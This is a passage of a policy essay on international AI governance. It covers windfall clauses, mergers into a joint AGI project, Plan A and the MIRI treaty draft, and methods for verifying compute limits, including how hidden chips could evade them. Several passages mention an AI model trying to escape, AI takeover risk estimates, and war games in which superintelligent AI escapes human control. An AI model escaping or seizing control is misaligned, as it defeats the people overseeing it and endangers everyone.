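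For example, suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. Without a clause, its safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. If both teams pledge half the prize to causes with a d of 0.2, enmity falls to 0.28 and the safety level rises to 0.72, so the risk drops to 28%. The leader gives away half of its winnings but is much more likely to have any, so its expected value from the race rises from 0.40 to 0.65. Its best choice is to pledge about 65%, the smallest share that makes it completely safe. This raises its expected value to 0.87.

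More generally, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities can benefit from a suitable clause if

d ≤ 1/(1 + s),

where s is the safety level it would choose without one, and s is less than 1. A leader that is far enough ahead to be completely safe anyway has nothing to gain and no reason to sign.

Companies could also sign before anyone knows who is ahead. In that case, only a promise to give away the whole prize guarantees complete safety, but the teams may still want to make it. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 0.5, they benefit from the promise if d is no more than about 0.4. With five teams and e = 1, the limit is 0.93, because the race is so dangerous that each team would rather give everything to causes it hates than take part.

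Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company can benefit from a safer race without taking on the clause's obligations. This gives each company a good reason to join if the others do, but it also lets any one company block the agreement. For example, if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed but Moonshot didn't, the clause would not bind any of them.

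Collecting the money is also a problem. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with AGI might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The model also treats the prize as divisible, which is true of profits but not of a country's decisive military advantage. A windfall clause therefore seems more useful between companies than between the United States and China.

### Who has to join

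The Armstrong model supports mergers because they leave fewer teams and because former rivals who share the result have less reason to fear one another's success. With µ = 2, an enmity of 1 and public knowledge of everyone's capabilities, merging five teams into two reduces the risk of disaster from 67% to 42%. Merging those two reduces it to zero, because a team with no rival can be as careful as it likes. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last merger, which is likely to be the hardest to arrange.

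A partial merger might barely reduce the risk if it makes the remaining rivals more hostile. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 45%. If those teams merge into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, and each regards the other's victory as a disaster, so that enmity rises to 1, the risk falls only to 42%.

Which teams merge also matters. In the example with capabilities of 1.5, 1.4 and 0.9, suppose the two weaker teams merge and reach 1.5. The leader loses its lead, and the risk rises from 90% to 100%. A European project that caught up with the Americans could have a similar effect.

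These figures leave out a lot, including that a merged team would probably be more capable than any of its members, and that a project with no competitors could still make mistakes or rush to meet a politician's deadline. But they count against an Intelsat for AGI that includes only democracies, unless the chip controls are strong enough to keep China far behind.

Negotiations over who controls the project could start another race, because if votes depended on investment or computing power, every country would have a reason to build as much as possible before signing. The Baruch Plan failed partly because the Soviet Union expected to lose every vote. One remedy is to fix each country's share of the vote early, while the countries are still unsure who would win. Another is to start with temporary terms, as Intelsat did, though China would be very unlikely to join a project in which the United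 States had a permanent majority.

### Secrets, delays and speed

A shared project would be an obvious target for spies. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret for years although 130,000 people worked on it. The Soviet Union, however, learned of it through spies before the public did. One of the most damaging spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, so admitting partners carries a real risk. On the other hand, companies already employ people from many countries and have much weaker security than a military laboratory. One well-guarded site might be safer than six badly guarded ones, even if a theft from it would be worse. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban but admit fewer to the most sensitive research.

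International projects can also be very slow. Seven members, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, agreed in 2006 to build the fusion reactor ITER. They hoped to switch it on in 2016, but in 2024 they put back the start of research to 2034. A similar delay in building AGI would allow more time for safety work, but would be welcome only if nobody outside the project could use the time to overtake it. Slow decisions are more worrying in an emergency. If a model tried to escape, the staff would need authority to shut it down without a vote. The members could reserve their votes for decisions to train or release a more powerful model, where a few weeks of argument would do less harm.

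The opposite worry is that pooling chips and researchers would bring AGI sooner. This is likely if the project still has competitors, because it would have a strong incentive to use its extra resources to win. A monopoly could choose to go slowly, and MAGIC's rules would require it to stop whenever it couldn't prove that the next step was safe. But the members would have to keep to those rules for years while voters and companies asked for the benefits of AGI.

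### One project or several

The most serious objection to a single project is the power it would have. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, quickly raise an army and disarm every other country without bloodshed. If so, whoever controlled the project would in effect decide how the world was governed, even if no one had intended this.

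Making the project international does not necessarily solve the problem. A government can take over a company that becomes too powerful. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding the equipment needed to make chips. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* observes that these measures would be less likely to work against a group of governments, which would have more military power, could control the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer countries outside to object.

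Supporters of a joint project reply that its members could restrain one another. Voting rules like Intelsat's would force the United States to win over at least some allies. But a country that held the only copy of the model could ignore the votes. The Forethought proposal would therefore spread control of the chips and the model weights among the members, so that no country could easily run the AI alone.

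Keeping several projects would preserve some outside checks, and different groups might find better ways to make AI safe. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that putting all safety research in one place could slow it down. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories that work together but set their own scientific directions. Supporters of decentralisation would want far more than ten, under different owners.

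But even with several projects, self-improving AI could turn a short lead into an enormous one. The leader would then have a monopoly, without the voting rules or shared ownership that a joint project could have agreed in advance. A single project is therefore easier to justify if one expects progress to be too rapid for rivals to keep up.

Forethought's proposal calls for a temporary monopoly and would avoid making major decisions permanent where possible. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because the United States gave up its majority when the terms were renegotiated. But a country that controlled AGI would have much more to lose by keeping its word than the United States did by giving up control of telephone satellites.

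## Limits that rivals could verify

Rivals could also keep their own AI projects and agree to the same limits. But a country that secretly broke the limits could overtake one that obeyed them, so each side would want a way to check that the other was complying.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. Its year-by-year scenario describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios first reported it on 9 July (*First look*, 2026).

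Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, and a blog post called *Executive summary* describe the main steps:

1. Each country declares its AI chips. The two governments trace the rest through sales records, and the authors expect them to find 98.5% of all existing chips.
2. Companies stop training new models but keep serving customers with the ones they have.
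3. The governments take joint control of new chips and send them, along with the old ones, to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.
4. Companies resume training under a ceiling on how capable their models may be, and both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate. Companies must publish their research.
5. In the mid-2030s everyone stops at about the level of the best human experts. Large numbers of these AIs then work on how to make superintelligence safe.

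Each government would regulate its own companies. Other countries would follow the same rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Americans would receive a "citizens' dividend", which rises in the story from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. These sums depend on the economy nearly doubling every year, so they are a poor reason for a government to join.

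*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how each country would watch and threaten the other, but not how they would make decisions. This gap is serious because the countries would have to agree on what is safe each time they raised the ceiling.

### Starting with one country

Plan A begins with an international deal. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has since said that the United States should probably regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. He explained this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast recorded in late July. Soon afterwards, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested four rules, starting with the simplest:

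- **A pause.** Companies use all their compute to serve customers.
- **Fixed shares of compute.** Companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- **Older models only.** Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago.
- **A cap on risk.** Independent assessors estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company must keep it below about 1% a month.

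The government would choose only one of the middle two rules. Kokotajlo guesses that companies now use about half their compute for research and training, so cutting that share to 5% would be drastic.

The cap would still allow a very high risk. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 42%. The figure comes from an example meant only as an illustration, in which the risk of an AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% under the cap. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

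According to the paper, a well-run risk cap would be best, because it rewards companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. But nobody has a reliable way to measure a 1% chance of something that has never happened, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates. Auditors can check shares of compute more objectively.

The paper estimates that the American lead is four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. American rules alone could therefore gain about a year, while an international agreement might gain decades.

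### A stricter halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a much stricter deal. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. People could still use existing models.

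| | Plan A | American rules | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | The United States and China, joined later by others | The US government | A council that starts with the United States and China |
| What do they limit? | How capable models are | How companies use compute, or how much risk they take | The size of training runs, and research |
| What happens to AI research? | Companies publish it | Companies publish their safety research | Governments ban work that leads towards superintelligence |
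| How long does it last? | Until about 2040, or longer if necessary | About a year, unless China joins | Possibly decades |
| What do others gain? | Access to models and a share of the wealth | More compute for customers | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |

The limit of 10²⁴ is low. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation. Scher and colleagues prefer to be cautious because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it produces something dangerous.

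They accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without a ban, better algorithms would make the limits on training useless. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the banned research, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to detect it. Detecting it would still be much harder than inspecting buildings, because a researcher can work out a new algorithm on a whiteboard.

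Amodei's September essay ranked possible agreements by political difficulty, from a ban on a few dangerous uses up to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Ranking them by ease of verification would give a different order. Most governments would readily promise not to make biological weapons with AI, but counting chips would do little to check that they kept the promise, since a small model on one computer might be enough. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons to be similarly hard to verify. A speed limit would mostly apply to huge data centres, which are at least easy to find.

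### Checking what the chips are doing

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to check, partly because developers can't build frontier AI without it.

Verification starts with counting chips. If factories have sold a country a million chips and it declares 940,000, it has to account for the other 60,000. Inspectors can then visit the declared data centres and compare the chips' serial numbers with the factories' records.

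Electricity meters and infrared cameras can help find large sites that a country hasn't declared, but their readings don't easily show whether a building full of chips is training an AI or forecasting the weather. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Inspectors also need to know whether a declared data centre is training a model or only running one. One method is to limit the traffic between groups of chips, because answering users' questions requires sending far less data than exchanging training updates. At 10 megabytes per second and one byte per parameter, sending one full update for a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours. The low-communication methods that make decentralised training possible would weaken this check.

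Another method is to record the traffic and rerun a random sample of the work. If inspectors check one answer in a thousand, an operator that fakes 5,000 answers has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. The inspectors might see users' conversations or company secrets, so the method needs strong privacy protections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for an operator to prove that no undeclared work ran on its cluster. Somebody would still have to check that the declared work was allowed.

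A trusted server could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run these checks for under $1 million over several years.

Chips could also report how much work they have done. The H100 already has counters that measure this, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them.

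### What is ready

Ansari rated 20 methods of monitoring, verifying and enforcing limits on compute. The table gives the main ones.

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Available now | Physical inspections, power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records, export controls |
| Needs engineering | Chip registers, location checks by signal delay, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research; no working prototype | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
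| Only an idea | Training runs that can't start until several governments approve them electronically |

Some available methods work only if the operator cooperates. For example, software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

The methods a treaty most needs are among the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that counters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four to become widespread. Alexander expects the equipment for Plan A to take only one or two years. Both estimates could be right, because much of that equipment would sit outside the chips, on the data centre's network, and so could work with existing chips.

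But the designs are at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers what it calls a first, high-level design and asks readers to find its faults. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposes that an independent team try to break such systems and publish its failures as well as its successes. Amodo makes hardware and could profit from this work, but its suggestion is sensible.

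Ansari argues that chips don't need perfect protection, as long as tampering leaves marks that an inspector can find later. A government with a good laboratory could probably break into a few chips, but breaking into thousands would be very expensive.

### How many hidden chips it would take

Suppose a country wants to complete a secret run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, it does about 3.46 × 10¹⁹ a day, so

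chips × days = 10²⁴ / (3.46 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29,000.

The country could complete the run in 100 days with 289 chips, or in 29 days with 1,000. With only the 16 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored, it would take about five years.

A run of 10²⁶ operations, closer to the size of recent frontier models, would need 28,900 chips instead of 289. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the larger number would draw 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But 289 chips would draw only 0.4 megawatts, about as much as 320 homes.

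These numbers fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The next table shows how many chips would then be enough to train an equally capable model in 100 days.

| Years from now | A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today | A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289 | 28,900 |
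| 1 | 96 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 11 | 1,100 |

After three years, the 16 permitted chips would be more than enough to train the smaller model. Training it would also take only about 4 × 10²² operations, far below the banned level. After seven years, 13 chips could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ model, although they might not have enough memory to hold it.

Progress could also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would suddenly let 40 chips do the work of 289. A limit on computation therefore has to keep falling unless governments can also slow research.

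In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that Plan A is too weak on this point and that governments should stop researchers from sharing advances. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another contributor preferred to let research continue and restrict the supply of chips. He thought the chip restrictions alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

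### Secret sites and missing chips

Many chips are already hard to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A single cluster equivalent to 66,000 H100s, a tenth of the central estimate, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 44 days.

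Many of the smuggled chips may be in ordinary data centres, and China could declare them if it knew where they were. Kokotajlo worries that it doesn't know, in which case China might want a deal but be unable to prove that it was keeping its side. He favours either enforcing the export controls properly or dropping them, since weak controls encourage smuggling.

Even Plan A expects 1.5% of chips to stay hidden. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, roughly what its scenario assumes for early 2029, the hidden 3 million could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a day. Because secret training would still be possible, Plan A depends on the monitored projects having 65 times as many chips and staying far ahead. It calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

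Kokotajlo adds that if a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's giant data centres could probably do it in months, so racing would be even more dangerous. This is a good argument for seeking a deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would last. Plan A would also help secret projects by publishing research they could copy.

The MIRI draft has a different weakness in that a complete halt needs better detection than a slowdown. If every known project stops, a secret one can overtake them just by continuing.

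Ordinary devices are a smaller problem for now, because nobody could secretly enlist enough of them to train a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers.

### Breaking the deal openly

A country could also stop cooperating and race with the chips it had declared. The longer the deal lasted, the more chips each side would have. Kokotajlo suggests that if superintelligence was a year away in 2029, the extra chips might bring it within a month by 2033. The country with the most chips would benefit most, and Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as many as China.

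Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares these chips to dry wood that a spark could ignite. If a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow and the risk without a deal at only 10%, a deal that collapsed could leave the world much worse off. Making a race faster adds little danger if the race would almost certainly be fatal anyway.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's new chips. The chips might stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centres without attacking the other's home territory.

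The codes rely on off-switches that don't exist yet. The threat may also be hard to believe, because a country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, and by then much of its economy would run on them. China might expect the United States to tolerate some cheating. Kokotajlo wants the damage to be severe so that nobody uses the threat in a dispute over tariffs, but this also means that small violations could go unpunished.

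The MIRI draft leaves existing chips in place too. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them, which could force a country to spend ten years or more rebuilding before it could race. They chose the milder version because it seemed politically easier and let people keep using AI.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does something similar with nuclear material. Countries declare what they have, and inspectors compare the records with what they find and use seals and cameras to detect tampering. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could start counting there, as they do at uranium enrichment plants.

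But the IAEA counts nuclear material, and the amount needed for a bomb hardly changes. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough, and engineers can't cut that to a third every year. Nuclear work can also leave radioactive traces for inspectors to find, whereas a chip that has trained a banned model looks like any other. And a stolen copy of a finished model is a working AI, whereas someone who copies the plans for a bomb still has to get the plutonium.

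Kokotajlo points out another difference from nuclear weapons that may make an AI deal easier. A country's AI might turn against it or help its president become a dictator, which its nuclear weapons are unlikely to do. Each side therefore has a reason to limit its own AI as well as its rival's.

Good inspections don't guarantee that a treaty will last. Alexander notes that the American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons held for decades, but Russia suspended its part in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after about three years, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it.

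### Whether governments would agree

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes three things that safety depends on: better safety techniques, accurate estimates of risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. His case for restraint is easy to accept in principle, since knowing that an AI is dangerous helps little if nobody can stop building it, but it is much less certain that rival governments could manage it.

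Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He suspects that Chinese leaders don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. American leaders may see little reason to stop while they are ahead. The 2026 summits produced no limit on the pace.

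Governments can change position quickly, though. Kokotajlo's example is the Trump administration, which went from opposing AI regulation to using export controls to stop Anthropic deploying a model. His team has also run about 100 war games, in which the United States and China quite often agree to shut down their AI, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI has escaped human control. Inspectors could be ready sooner if governments started compiling chip registers and testing monitoring equipment now, which they can do without a treaty.
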